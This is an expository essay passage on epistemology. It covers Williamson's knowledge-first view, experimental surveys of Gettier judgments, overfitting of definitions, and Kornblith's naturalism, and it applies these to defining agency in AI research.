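Williamson proposes the rule that one should assert something only if one knows it. Times Higher Education's *Knowledge turned upside down* explains his reasoning with the sentence "John is in town but I don't know that he is". The sentence could easily be true, yet it is very odd to say. The rule explains why, since the speaker admits in the second half to having no right to assert the first.

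The same review raises the worry that the rule is too strong. If Smith tells a colleague that Jones owns a Ford, he breaks the rule, although his evidence is excellent. In *Knowledge First*, Williamson (2014) replies that people often confuse justifications with excuses. He now says that a belief is fully justified only if it is knowledge, so Smith has only a good excuse for his. Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew, who debate him in the same volume, imagine that you explore protected land with a permit that is a perfect forgery. They think it is natural to say that you were justified in passing the "No Trespassing" signs, whereas on Williamson's view you were only blameless.

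If full justification requires knowledge, then Gettier's cases do not involve fully justified belief, and "fully justified true belief" describes all cases of knowledge and no others. This does not rescue the old definition, because we would need to know what knowledge is before we could say when a belief is fully justified.

### What the failures support

It is easy to confuse three claims in this debate:

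- Nobody has found a correct analysis of knowledge.
- No correct analysis exists.
- Knowledge is *explanatorily basic*: we should use it to explain belief and evidence, instead of using them to explain knowledge.

Thirty years of refuted definitions are strong evidence that nobody has found an analysis of knowledge. Williamson thinks they also support the claim that none exists, since we should expect a series of more and more complicated definitions and counterexamples if there is nothing to find. They do give that claim some support, but we should also expect such a series if the correct analysis were very long, or if some of the judgments that refuted definitions were mistaken, as Williamson later suspected. The failures are also less varied than they look, because most of the definitions had the form "true belief plus X".

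There is an argument that some correct set of conditions must exist. Suppose that whenever one person knows something and another does not, their situations also differ in some other way. We could then in principle describe every possible case of knowledge without mentioning knowledge, and join the descriptions with "or". The resulting definition would be infinitely long and explain nothing, but it would be right in every case. So the claim that no analysis exists is plausible only if it means that there is no analysis we could write down and learn from. Williamson supports this weaker claim by suggesting that English without "know" and related words might not have the vocabulary to state the conditions.

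The argument also shows why his proof about parents does not carry over to knowledge. Facts about ancestry don't include everything parenthood depends on, whereas epistemologists allow themselves to mention any fact that isn't itself about knowledge.

The failure to define knowledge gives hardly any support to the claim that knowledge is explanatorily basic. Perhaps nobody can define "table" either, but no science takes tables as its starting point. Williamson was at first tempted to conclude that knowledge does not matter very much, because philosophers can use belief, truth and justification instead. He changed his mind around 1986, when he began to notice arguments that failed because they used some combination of those ideas where they needed knowledge. Examples like these are the right kind of evidence that knowledge is basic, and Williamson accepts that people should judge his approach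 by its results.

As further evidence, Williamson cites psychological research suggesting that children understand ignorance before they understand error. According to Cognition and Culture's *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?*, Phillips and Norby argue that tracking what others know and do not know is enough for understanding other minds, even without an idea of false belief. The article casts doubt on whether failing to know a fact is a mental state, however. The order in which people learn two ideas also does not settle which one explains the other, since children learn about water long before hydrogen.

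### Why most concepts may lack definitions

The failure to define knowledge would be less surprising if most other concepts had no definition either. Jerry Fodor argued in his 1998 book *Concepts* that hardly any concepts have one. If people understood "bachelor" by recalling the definition "unmarried man", words with complicated definitions should make sentences harder to understand than words with simple ones. Psychologists had looked for this effect and had not found it. Defenders of definitions can say that people assemble a concept from its parts when they first learn it and afterward use it as a single unit. Fodor answered that studies of children had found no stage at which the parts were still separate.

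He concluded that concepts are like atoms, in that having one never requires having any other, as Stainton and Viger (2000) explain in their review of the book. This goes well beyond the evidence about definitions, and many psychologists prefer a different view. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes Eleanor Rosch's proposal that people sort things by *prototypes*, sets of features that members of a category typically have. A penguin is a bird because it shares enough of these features, even though it can't fly. People take longer to classify such unusual members and make more mistakes about them.

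These findings concern what happens in people's minds when they use a concept, and a definition can be correct even if nobody uses it to classify anything. People recognized water for thousands of years before chemists discovered what it is made of. Fodor allowed that being a bachelor and being an unmarried man may be the same thing, even if a person can think of a bachelor without thinking "unmarried". His evidence therefore counts strongly against analyses meant to describe the structure of a concept, but much less against an analysis meant only to say what knowledge is. *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar case against necessary and sufficient conditions and uses Gettier's problem as an example, so the same qualification applies.

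Michael Huemer (2015), in *The Failure of Analysis and the Nature of Concepts*, tries to explain why philosophers' definitions get cases wrong. He blames the theory, which he traces to John Locke, that concepts are things in the mind that we can inspect and that most consist of simpler concepts. If this were true, defining knowledge should be fairly easy, because we could look at the concept and list its parts.

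Huemer instead holds that understanding a word consists mainly of dispositions, or tendencies, to apply it in some situations and not in others, which we acquire by hearing how other people use it. *Wittgensteinian View of Concepts (The Failure of Analysis)* (2023) explains that he thinks we learn little by reflecting on a concept directly, and more by using these dispositions. This is why philosophers rely on cases. When we read about Smith and the Ford, we find ourselves using the word "know" or refusing to, and this shows us something about our understanding that we could not have found by introspection.

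Each word can be pictured as covering a region on a map of all possible situations. Countless past uses of "know" have shaped the edge of its region, and different past uses have shaped the edges of "believe", "justified" and "reliable". A definition of knowledge claims that the region for "know" is exactly the area where some of the other regions overlap, but there is no reason to expect an exact match. If the overlap is too large, a philosopher can add a condition to exclude the excess, but that condition will probably also exclude some real knowledge. Many of the repairs after 1963 failed in this way.

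Huemer's account is plausible, but it does not fully explain the record. On his account, we would expect errors scattered around the edge of the region, but Zagzebski's recipe produces one particular kind of error from any condition that lets luck make a false belief true. His account also allows for short definitions that are right nearly all the time, and it applies only to words we learn from examples. If someone introduces a word by defining it, as philosophers did with "sensitivity" and "safety" in their technical senses, the definition is correct from the start.

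### Critics of knowledge first and defenders of analysis

Williamson's claim that knowing is a mental state has met strong resistance. On the usual view, the mental part of knowing that it is raining is the belief, and the rain is outside the mind. Williamson replies that philosophers already accept that mental states can depend on the outside world. For example, a person can have beliefs about tigers only through some contact with tigers, however indirect. Someone who had met only a different species that looked the same would have beliefs about that species instead.

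In *Is knowing a state of mind?* (2009), Elizabeth Fricker objects that one can accept this and still deny that knowing is a mental state. The tiger example shows that *what* a person believes can depend on the surroundings, but not that the surroundings can also determine whether the person's mental attitude is knowing or merely believing. Aidan McGlynn, in *Knowledge First?* (2014), is also skeptical of Williamson's arguments for the thesis. Fricker's objection seems right, since Williamson needs a separate argument about attitudes, which he tries to supply by pointing to how knowledge explains actions. But even if that argument fails, knowledge might still have no analysis.

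Dougherty and Rysiew offer a simple explanation of why knowing requires believing, which is that knowledge is a kind of belief, just as a cat is a kind of mammal. This is simpler than Williamson's account, but it does not show that knowledge can be analyzed. Red is a kind of color, yet that does not mean we can define it as color plus some further condition. Dougherty and Rysiew also accept that knowledge may have no neat analysis, and they quote Plantinga's remark that there may be no "short and snappy list of conditions" for warrant, but they do not think the lack of such an analysis requires putting knowledge first.

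Frank Jackson defends conceptual analysis by pointing to how well people agree about new cases. Students who have never heard of Gettier usually judge his stories as epistemologists do. Jackson thinks they must be following some pattern, even if nobody has stated it. English speakers likewise follow rules of grammar that linguists have to work hard to write down. If he is right, the lack of a short formula for knowledge does not show that there is no pattern to discover.

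Jackson and Huemer both think that dispositions to judge cases guide people's use of "know", and Huemer can accept that these dispositions form a pattern. They disagree about whether anyone can usefully describe the pattern in other words. The comparison with grammar somewhat supports Jackson, because linguists have found many rules that speakers could not have stated. But linguists state these rules in new technical terms, whereas most definitions of knowledge use ordinary words or terms built from them. Williamson replies that even if Jackson's kind of analysis succeeded, it would not show that belief is more basic than knowledge.

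Colin McGinn, in *Footnote to "Is Knowledge True Justified Belief?"*, defends the analysis of knowledge by accepting a lower standard for it. He distinguishes a "strong" analysis, which meets the classic standard, from a "weak" one, and thinks justified true belief is an excellent weak analysis. He also believes a strong analysis is possible if we define knowledge as non-accidental true belief. This definition is close to Unger's 1968 proposal and shares the difficulty of specifying what kind of accident matters.

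### Reasoning with an undefined term

Even if "agent" has no useful definition either, researchers could still prove theorems about agents from assumptions about them. Mathematicians, for example, leave "set" undefined and reason from axioms about sets, such as that any two sets with the same members are identical.

Epistemic logic, the mathematical study of knowledge, works in this way. It writes KP for "the agent knows that P", where "agent" just means whoever has the knowledge. Two common assumptions are that whatever someone knows is true, and that anyone who knows "P and Q" knows P and knows Q. They are enough to prove that nobody can ever know "P, but I don't know that P":

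1. Suppose someone knows that P is true and that they do not know P.
2. Then they know P, because they know both halves of the statement.
3. They also know that they do not know P.
4. Whatever someone knows is true, so they do not know P, which contradicts step 2.

This result also completes Williamson's explanation of the odd sentence about John. If we should say only what we know, and nobody can know that sentence, then nobody should say it. The argument doesn't depend on how knowledge is defined, or on whether it can be defined at all.

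Epistemic logicians usually add a model made of *possible worlds*, complete ways that things might be. KP is true in a world if P is true in every world that might be the actual one, for all the person knows. Suppose Ann has looked at a coin under a cup and seen heads, and Bob has not looked. For Ann, only worlds with heads are possible, so she knows the coin shows heads. For Bob, worlds with heads and worlds with tails are both possible, so he doesn't know. But if Bob saw Ann look, in all of those worlds Ann knows which side is up, so Bob knows that she knows. Williamson notes that this is not an analysis, because "for all the person knows" already uses the idea of knowledge.

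The model also gives probabilities. If a die has landed and Carol knows only that the number is even, three equally likely worlds remain. The number is above three in two of them, so on her evidence the probability that it is above three is two thirds.

Users of epistemic logic choose further axioms to suit their purpose. Computer scientists and economists often assume that people who don't know something know that they don't know it. This is false of Smith, who doesn't know that Jones owns a Ford but thinks he knows it. But the assumption is harmless in many problems about how information passes between people, where modelling such mistakes would only complicate the mathematics. Williamson drops the assumption because he wants to study these mistakes.

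Axioms can fail to distinguish the concept they describe from other concepts, and this limitation matters for research on agency. True belief also obeys both assumptions in the proof above, if anyone who believes "P and Q" believes each half. By the same proof, nobody can truly believe "P, but I don't truly believe that P". So these assumptions can't distinguish knowledge from a lucky true belief, and they can't settle Gettier's cases. The theorem is useful partly because it is so general, but its generality also means that it can't help anyone decide who has knowledge.

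A theory of agents could similarly leave "agent" undefined and assume, for instance, that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Its theorems would then hold for anything that met the assumptions, whether or not people would call it an agent. *Optimisation Measures* used a related method to arrive at expected utility.

This approach would suit researchers who want to prove what agents will do, but would not be enough for an engineer who has to find out whether a trained network contains an agent. The engineer also needs a way to check that the assumptions hold for the network, which includes deciding what its "preferences" are. When we model Ann and Bob, we rely on our ordinary ability to tell who knows where the coin is, which we have practiced all our lives. We have had much less practice at recognizing goals in a neural network, and Filan's liver example suggests that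 it is easy to attribute a goal to something that has none.

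## The view that the judgments about cases are unreliable or inconsistent

When a definition of knowledge has conflicted with a widely shared judgment about a case, epistemologists have nearly always kept the judgment and rejected the definition. If these judgments are unreliable or inconsistent, philosophers may have rejected a correct definition or tried to fit judgments that no definition could fit. The long series of failed definitions may then tell us little about knowledge.

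The judgments could be faulty in three ways:

- **Disagreement:** different people judge the same case differently.
- **Inconsistency:** no definition could satisfy all of one person's judgments.
- **Shared error:** people agree with one another, and their judgments fit together, but some of the judgments are false.

### How inconsistent judgments produce an endless cycle

Suppose Ann leaves her pen in a drawer and goes to lunch. While she is away, a colleague replaces it with another pen. Ann still believes there is a pen in the drawer, and she is right. Now imagine ten versions of this story. In version 1 the new pen is exactly like the old one, and in each later version it is slightly less similar, until in version 10 it is a goose quill. Ben judges that in version 1 Ann knows there is a pen in the drawer, and that in version 10 she doesn't. He also judges that the difference between any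 two neighboring versions is too small to change whether she knows.

No definition can satisfy Ben, because the answer has to change somewhere between version 1 and version 10. If a definition puts the change between versions 4 and 5, Ben will object that those two hardly differ. If a philosopher revises the definition to put the change between versions 7 and 8, Ben will make the same objection. There are only nine places to put the change, but after all nine have failed, someone can return to an earlier one in different words, so the cycle can continue forever even if nobody reasons badly.

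Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, gives a real example of conflicting judgments about knowledge. Each of these claims seems true to many people:

1. People whose evidence is identical also have identical knowledge.
2. Each of us knows a lot about the world outside our own mind.
3. Some possible victims of massive deception have the same evidence as we do.
4. Whatever someone knows is true.

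Suppose you know there is a table in front of you. By claims 1 and 3, a deceived person with the same evidence also knows there is a table in front of them. By claim 4 there must be a table there, but the deceived person is hallucinating it. So at least one of the claims is false, and every definition of knowledge will conflict with something that seems true.

This conflict helps explain why philosophers still argue about skepticism, but it doesn't explain Gettier's success. A philosopher can give up one of the four claims and keep the rest. Williamson, for example, rejects claim 3. He thinks a person's evidence is whatever that person knows, and the deceived person knows less than we do. The judgment that Smith doesn't know Brown's location doesn't depend on which claim we reject.

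### Surveys of Gettier judgments

Experimental philosophers test philosophical judgments by surveying people. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave students in the United States a story about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years. Bob therefore believes she drives an American car. He doesn't realize that someone stole the Buick and Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. About a quarter of the students with a Western background said Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car. So did slightly more than half of those with an East Asian background and about three fifths of those with a South Asian background. The researchers argued that if Gettier judgments vary by culture, important projects in epistemology are in trouble.

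The two Asian groups had only 23 people each. Kim and Yuan (2015) repeated the study in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in the Gettier Car Case Intuition* and reported no difference between cultures. In *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, Weinberg accepts that his original finding was wrong.

Edouard Machery, Stich and colleagues then tested two Gettier stories in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan. In every country, well under half the participants said the person in the story had knowledge. A smaller difference was that participants outside the United States attributed knowledge more often in one story than in the other, while the Americans treated the two alike.

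*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2017) extended this work to 24 sites and 17 languages. Participants read about Paul, whose wife, Mary Jones, is late coming home. He phones a hospital, which confirms that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash, and he rushes out to drive there. The patient is another woman with the same name, but Paul's wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. The researchers asked whether Paul knew that his wife was in hospital. They then asked again, offering the answer that he "thought he knew", because people sometimes say "know" when they only mean that someone feels certain.

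The researchers analyzed the answers of 2,230 of the 2,838 participants. They left out people who had misunderstood the story and people who thought Paul's belief was unjustified, since the second group could deny that he knows without disagreeing with the JTB definition. The tendency to deny knowledge varied in strength. On the first question, people in 15 countries were more likely than people in France to say that Paul did not know. People who did well on a short test of careful reasoning were also more likely to say so than people who got every question on it wrong.

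### Barns, animals and replaced watches

The evidence is weaker for cases like the barn façades. In 2015 John Turri and colleagues told participants about Darrel, who correctly identifies an animal. He does not know that it is the only one of its species in the area, among many animals of another species that looks almost identical. Other participants read the same story without the look-alikes. The two groups attributed knowledge at rates that did not differ significantly, but with only 98 people, the comparison could easily have missed a small difference.

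*Registered Replication Report* (Hall, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) tested Darrel's story and two other Gettier stories on 4,724 people in 19 regions. Each participant judged both Gettier cases and ordinary cases of justified true belief. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary cases. Darrel's story produced the smallest difference, about as small as in the original study. People seem slightly less willing to say that Darrel knows, but this is a weak reason to reject a definition. Goldman gave up his causal definition because of the barn façades.

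Judgments also vary widely between stories that seem to have the same structure. *Knowledge attribution, socioeconomic status, and education*, a British survey, found that 25 percent of respondents attributed knowledge in the story about Jill's car, but 72 percent did so in a story about a watch that someone secretly replaces with another. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, who devised the watch story, think the difference is that its main character had seen his own watch before it was replaced, so he started with good evidence of the real thing. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey tested this explanation in the United States and India, and some of their results don't fit the idea that the effect is the same in both countries.

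Weinberg collects other influences that have no obvious connection with knowledge:

- People find a Gettier case less convincing as a case of ignorance if they have just read about a justified false belief.
- They are more willing to attribute knowledge when the luckily true belief comes from a stopped clock than when it comes from what somebody said.
- They are more willing to say that someone knew an action would have a certain effect if the effect is harmful.
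- They attribute knowledge more often when a replacement object closely resembles the original, much as Ben does with Ann's pen.

In one experiment, participants read a story in which a detective "thought" a suspect was guilty and was right by luck. When they later filled in the missing verb from memory, nearly half wrote that the detective "knew". This suggests that readers may not notice that a belief is true by luck unless a question draws their attention to it.

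According to *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, the judgments vary only negligibly between demographic groups, and order and wording have small to moderate effects. People from many cultures tend to deny that someone like Paul or Smith has knowledge, so disagreement is a poor explanation for the failure of JTB. It is a better explanation for the disputes about later definitions, because many of those disputes depended on barn façades and other cases where the judgments are less stable.

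### Whether Gettier relied on intuition

Max Deutsch defends Gettier without relying on surveys. He says Gettier gave an argument about Smith and did not just appeal to how the case strikes us. On this reading, Smith lacks knowledge because the coins he counted are not the coins that make his belief true.

Sękowski (2022), in *Concept Revision, Concept Application and the Role of Intuitions in Gettier Cases*, points out that the argument also has to assume that whenever someone knows something, some of the facts that led them to believe it also make it true. This premise is close to a causal condition on knowledge, and it has counterexamples. In Goldman's example, you know about your friend's trip downtown before it happens, so the trip can't have led you to believe it would happen. Most people are surer that Smith lacks knowledge than of any general premise that would prove it. Deutsch may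 be right about what Gettier wrote, but the judgment about the case still supports the argument more than the argument supports it.

### Weatherson's case for keeping a simple theory

Even a judgment that everyone shares can be false. Weatherson observes that philosophers accept this in ethics. Utilitarians say that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, which implies that it could be right to punish an innocent person. Most people find this wrong, and philosophers count it against utilitarianism, but few treat it as an instant refutation. Epistemologists, by contrast, rejected JTB because of a few odd cases.

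Weatherson proposes four tests for a definition:

1. It should agree with most of our judgments about cases, especially the strong ones.
2. It should not have unacceptable theoretical consequences.
3. It should pick out something theoretically important, and do so in terms that are themselves important.
4. It should be simple.

JTB does badly on the first test because of Gettier's cases, but it may do better than its rivals on the others. If so, it could be the best definition overall, in which case we would be wrong to judge that Smith lacks knowledge.

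Weatherson argues that we could all be wrong about when "know" applies, even though its meaning depends on how we use it. He draws on David Lewis's theory that a word refers to the property that best combines fitting most of our use of the word with being *natural*, which means that the things that have it are genuinely alike. People who once called whales fish were making a mistake, not using "fish" with a different meaning that included whales, because whales are unlike most of the other things they called fish in the ways that matter most. Perhaps we make a similar mistake when we deny that Smith's belief is knowledge.

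The comparison with whales also shows what is missing from the argument. Biologists can list many important features that whales share with other mammals but not with fish. Nobody has given a similar list of what Smith's belief about Barcelona has in common with ordinary knowledge, beyond the three conditions of JTB. Smith's belief also differs from knowledge in being easier to lose, as Williamson pointed out.

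Peter Klein raised a related objection in conversation with Weatherson. He suggested that Gettier's cases reveal two kinds of justified true belief, those whose justification is connected with their truth and those in which the two coincide by accident. If these kinds have little in common, then "justified true belief" is not a natural property, and JTB loses its main advantage. Weatherson found this argument compelling at first sight. He also thought it used counterexamples better, because it explains what is wrong with the theory instead of just showing that a case conflicts with it.

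Weinberg raises the practical difficulty that nobody knows how to measure naturalness. It is therefore hard to say whether justified true belief is more or less natural than, for instance, true belief from a reliable process. Knowledge itself might be more natural than either.

Weinberg has a different argument for keeping JTB as a possibility. Scientists with unreliable measurements prefer simpler theories, because a complicated theory is more likely to fit the mistakes. His motto is "more noise means simpler curves". Since judgments about Gettier cases are noisy, and such cases are rare and strange, he thinks we should hesitate to complicate the definition of knowledge to accommodate them. He concludes only that philosophers do not yet know how to weigh JTB's simplicity against its poor fit with these judgments, not that JTB is true.

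The weakness of this argument is that random errors tend to cancel out. Even if people were answering partly at random, a large survey would reveal the underlying pattern, and the large surveys show a tendency to deny knowledge. To dismiss that tendency, we would need a reason to think people's judgments are all wrong in the same direction.

### Rules of thumb that mislead everyone

In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson (2024) looks for such reasons in *heuristics*, quick rules of thumb that usually give the right answer. For example, people sniff food to check whether it is safe, but some spoiled food smells fine.

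The opening chapter, *Heuristics*, describes a heuristic that people use without noticing. Suppose Mary was in London when a man whistled at her, and she took a step toward him and slapped him. If asked where she slapped him, we answer "London". We assume that a single step doesn't take anyone out of London, though if that were always true, nobody could walk out of the city. Williamson calls this the *persistence heuristic* and sums it up as "small changes don't matter". Ben seems to use it when he says that two neighboring versions of Ann's story can't differ in whether she knows.

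If everyone uses the same heuristic, everyone will make the same mistakes, and repeating a survey in another country will only reproduce them. Camouflage, for example, can fool people everywhere because they all use the edges of colored patches as a guide to the edges of objects. Thinking harder about a case may not help either, if we still use the same heuristic. So the agreement that Machery and colleagues found is good evidence that the Gettier judgment is widespread, but it can't by itself show that the judgment is true.

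Williamson does not conclude that philosophers should stop using cases. Natural scientists also get false results from experiments, and they find ways to limit the damage. He thinks philosophers are especially vulnerable to error when they let one counterexample refute a theory for good, because a single false judgment can then eliminate a true theory.

### Fitting every point

Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, compares the repairs to definitions with a mistake that scientists call overfitting. Suppose we measure some quantity y at n different values of x. We can always find a polynomial of degree n − 1 that goes through every point:

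y = a₁xⁿ⁻¹ + a₂xⁿ⁻² + … + aₙ₋₁x + aₙ

This equation has n adjustable numbers, one for each measurement, so it can fit any measurements at all, including wrong ones.

To see what goes wrong, suppose y always equals x. We measure it at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and get 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the last measurement is too high by one. The curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/6 fits all four points perfectly. We make two more measurements, at x = 4 and x = 5, and both are correct. After each, we replace the curve with one that fits every point so far. The table compares these curves' predictions for x = 10, where the true value is 10, with those of the straight line that comes closest to the points.

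| Number of measurements | Prediction of the curve through every point | Prediction of the closest straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 130 | 12.8 |
| 5 | −710 | 11.0 |
| 6 | 1,810 | 10.4 |

The curves pass through every measurement, but their predictions swing more and more wildly, even though all the new measurements are correct. The straight line misses several points but gets steadily closer to the truth. The bad measurement also stands out from the line, which makes it easier to find than with a curve that passes through every point.

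Williamson thinks epistemologists did something similar. When a definition was too weak, they added a condition with "and", and when it was too strong, they added an alternative with "or". The definitions grew longer without converging, and each failed on new cases. Few philosophers objected to the complexity, because they thought they were discovering the hidden structure of an ordinary concept. Williamson doubts this, since people use "know" quickly and easily, while even philosophers struggle to apply the long definitions.

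The comparison to overfitting fits some of the history better than the rest. The successive clauses about misleading truths, which began with Tom Grabit's mother, do look like adjustments to fit particular cases. But Nozick's sensitivity and Sosa's safety are short conditions that cover whole families of cases, and they fail for reasons that philosophers can state in general terms. Williamson also acknowledges that we can't count the adjustable parts of a definition the way we count the coefficients of a polynomial. Argumenta's call for papers on the book, *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, lists as an open question whether formal models could make such counting precise. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson adds that overfitting comes in degrees, so we should ask how much complexity a definition adds and what we gain from it.

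### Why Williamson still rejects JTB

It might seem that Williamson's ideas could rescue JTB. Perhaps knowledge is justified true belief after all, and a heuristic misleads us about Smith. Williamson says that anyone who defends JTB in this way must do four things:

1. identify the heuristic;
2. give independent evidence that people use it;
3. show how it leads them to deny knowledge in Gettier cases;
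4. explain why "know" nevertheless refers to justified true belief, and not to some other relation that fits the heuristic better and is absent in Gettier cases.

He knows of no promising attempt to meet any of these demands. They are reasonable, because without them anyone could dismiss an inconvenient judgment by blaming an unknown heuristic. The fourth demand is the hardest to meet. If people consistently decline to use "know" for beliefs that are true by luck, the simplest explanation is that the meaning of the word excludes such beliefs.

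Williamson also has objections to JTB that do not rely on Gettier's stories. We naturally say that a dog knows where its food is, but asking whether the dog is justified seems out of place. He also examines JTB in a simple mathematical model in which anyone who justifiably believes a claim also justifiably believes every "or" statement that contains it. Suppose Smith has the justified false belief F that Jones owns a Ford, and T is any truth. Smith then justifiably believes "F or T", which is true because T is. So in this model JTB implies that, because of one justified false belief, Smith knows a different "or" statement for every truth. No real person forms all these beliefs, but the model shows that Gettier's second case is one instance of a general pattern. Since the calculation and the judgments about cases both count against JTB, it is less likely that a faulty heuristic is responsible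 for both.

Williamson conjectures that misjudged cases have not led philosophers to reject a correct analysis of "know", "cause" or similar words, because he thinks there was no correct analysis of the kind they wanted. He therefore uses overfitting to explain why they kept producing longer definitions of knowledge, not why they missed the right one. The conjecture rests partly on his other reasons for thinking that knowledge cannot be analyzed. Someone who rejects those reasons could still suspect that an early, simple definition was nearly right and that philosophers rejected it because of one misjudged case.

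### Replies to Williamson

In his review of *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Daniel Greco (2025) calls Williamson "a paradigmatic bullet biter", meaning that he accepts strange consequences for the sake of a simple theory. (This is not the John Greco who defines knowledge by ability.) Daniel Greco's companion essay, *Biting Bullets*, gives an example of what philosophers lose by trying to accommodate everything. In the standard model of belief, a person who learns that a die has landed on a prime number automatically concludes that it shows 2, 3 or 5. Real people make mistakes about primes, so we might add possibilities in which 4 is prime. But the larger model then allows any such mistake, so it can't predict how the person will bet after learning that the number is prime unless we put in the answer by hand.

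Greco also mentions that modern AI systems seem to be an exception to the warning against complexity, since they have enormous numbers of adjustable parameters and still predict new data well. He reports Williamson's answer that philosophers usually want to understand something, and that a model with trillions of parameters gives little understanding even when its predictions are right. This answer suits the theory of knowledge, but it is less persuasive for an engineer who only needs a reliable detector of dangerous systems.

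In the discussion of Leiter's post *Williamson "the bullet-biter"* (2025), one philosopher objected that Williamson treats stable patterns in how people use words as mistakes. We can usually recognize a slip of the tongue because it departs from how competent speakers talk. If competent speakers all talk the same way, the philosopher argued, a theory of meaning should explain their usage rather than dismiss it. This objection is strong for the meanings of words, but the philosopher was less sure that it applies in metaphysics, where the judgments often come from people with an interest in the theory they are testing.

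Other commenters saw a conflict between Williamson's earlier view that evidence can't include anything false and his current view that philosophers work from "data", some of which are false. The two claims are consistent if data and evidence are different things, but a philosopher trying to decide whether a judgment is knowledge or the product of a bad heuristic has only the data to start from.

### Testing a definition of agency for overfitting

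Definitions of optimization that researchers have repaired to handle particular cases could easily be overfitted. Suppose we say that a thing optimizes for a goal if the goal is better achieved with the thing than without it. Filan's bottle cap refutes this definition, so we exclude rigid objects. His liver refutes the new version, so we exclude bodily organs. The definition now gets both cases right, but it still counts an umbrella as an optimizer, because an umbrella keeps its owner drier and is neither rigid nor an organ. We have added two exceptions without learning what was wrong with the original definition.

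Statisticians guard against overfitting by setting aside some of their data before they build a model, then testing the model on that data. Researchers could test a definition of agency the same way. They could collect forty systems, including thermostats, bacteria, companies, chess programs and trained neural networks, and ask a group of people to judge which are agents. They would then build the definition using a random half of the cases and test it on the other half. If a definition with seven clauses gets all twenty of the first cases right but only eleven of the others, while one with two clauses gets seventeen and sixteen, the longer definition is probably overfitted.

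The test works only if the second half of the cases is new. Everyone in the field has heard of the bottle cap, so it can't serve as a new case, and a researcher who revises the definition after seeing the results needs another set of cases for the next test. It would help if people who have not seen the definition chose the new systems. They should also choose many kinds of system. Glymour and his co-authors complained that philosophers studying causation had examined only a tiny fraction of the possible examples, and the same could be true here.

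Researchers can also remove one clause of a definition at a time and see which systems it then classifies differently. If the only change is to the case that prompted the clause, the clause is probably a patch. A clause that improves the classification of many unrelated systems is more likely to describe something real about agents.

Neither test can detect an error that people make in all the cases. If a heuristic leads everyone to see goals in anything that moves smoothly toward a place, people will make the same mistake in both halves of the cases, and a definition that copies the mistake will get a high score. To find such an error, researchers need to check the definition against something other than judgments. They could use it to predict which systems will find another route when someone blocks their usual one, and then test the prediction.

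## The view that analysis was aimed at the wrong target

Testing definitions of knowledge against people's judgments may be the wrong method even if the judgments are reliable. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), the philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues that most epistemologists have studied people's concept of knowledge and should instead study knowledge itself.

### Acids and rock samples

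In *on reflection*, an interview with Marshall, Kornblith compares knowledge with acids. Early chemists wanted to find out what acids are. They knew they understood acids poorly, so analyzing their own concept of an acid would mostly have shown them their own errors and omissions. He thinks experimental philosophers, who survey people's judgments, have the same wrong target as philosophers who consult their own judgments.

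Kornblith finds a use for judgments about cases. A rock collector gathers samples of an interesting stone, then examines them to find out what they have in common. As the collector learns more, some of the first samples may turn out to be a different stone. Obvious examples of knowledge can start an inquiry in the same way, and Kornblith grants that epistemologists learned important things from their cases. But he thinks these early judgments should carry little weight once there is a successful theory.

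He would also ignore many imaginary cases. We can imagine a rock with a combination of color and hardness that fits no category in geology, but if the laws of nature rule out such a rock, geologists don't need a category for it. This is a good reason to ignore some of the stranger counterexamples to definitions of knowledge. It doesn't apply to Gettier's own counterexamples, because they involve only events that the laws of nature allow, such as a man selling his Ford.

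Frank Jackson and Alvin Goldman object that anyone who abandons the ordinary concept of knowledge has changed the subject. Kornblith answers with the theory that words like "gold" refer to whatever kind most of the original samples belong to. On this theory, people could talk about gold even when beliefs central to their idea of it were false. If "knowledge" works the same way, epistemologists can revise the concept drastically and still be studying the same thing.

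The comparison assumes that the samples have something important in common. If the things we call knowledge turned out to be a random assortment, Kornblith would conclude that there is no such thing as knowledge. He thinks this is very unlikely, and that we can find out by checking whether a successful science needs the category of knowledge.

### Plovers, ravens and reliable belief

The science he chooses is cognitive ethology, which studies the minds of animals through their behavior. As Roth, in *Knowledge and its Place in Nature*, recounts, Kornblith's examples include piping plovers that lure predators away from their nests and ravens that distract a hawk to steal its egg. His argument runs roughly as follows:

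1. Ethologists can explain such complex behavior only by supposing that the animals have beliefs.
2. Belief is enough to explain what a single animal does. A plover that merely believes there is a fox nearby behaves just like one that knows it.
3. Belief is not enough to explain why a species has the powers of perception and memory that it has. Natural selection preserved these powers because they tend to produce true beliefs, which help animals to meet their needs.
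4. Ethologists use the word "knowledge" for the true beliefs that these reliable powers produce.
5. Knowledge therefore has a place in a successful science, and it is reliably produced true belief.

Kornblith concludes that knowledge is a *natural kind*, a grouping that exists in nature regardless of our concepts and that supports scientific generalizations. He follows the philosopher Richard Boyd, who described natural kinds as clusters of properties that tend to occur together because they reinforce one another or have a common cause. In knowledge, an animal's reliable cognitive abilities produce true beliefs, which lead to successful behavior, which helps the animal survive and pass on those abilities.

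Kornblith arrives at the same reliabilism that Goldman had reached by considering cases, so his contribution is the new argument for it. *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* (2007), a handout for a philosophy course, identifies the argument's weakest step as the one from non-accidental true beliefs to *reliably produced* ones. Kornblith makes this step quickly, and apparently from the armchair. The handout also suggests that if an explanation needs only reliably produced true beliefs, it may not matter to the explanation whether we call them knowledge.

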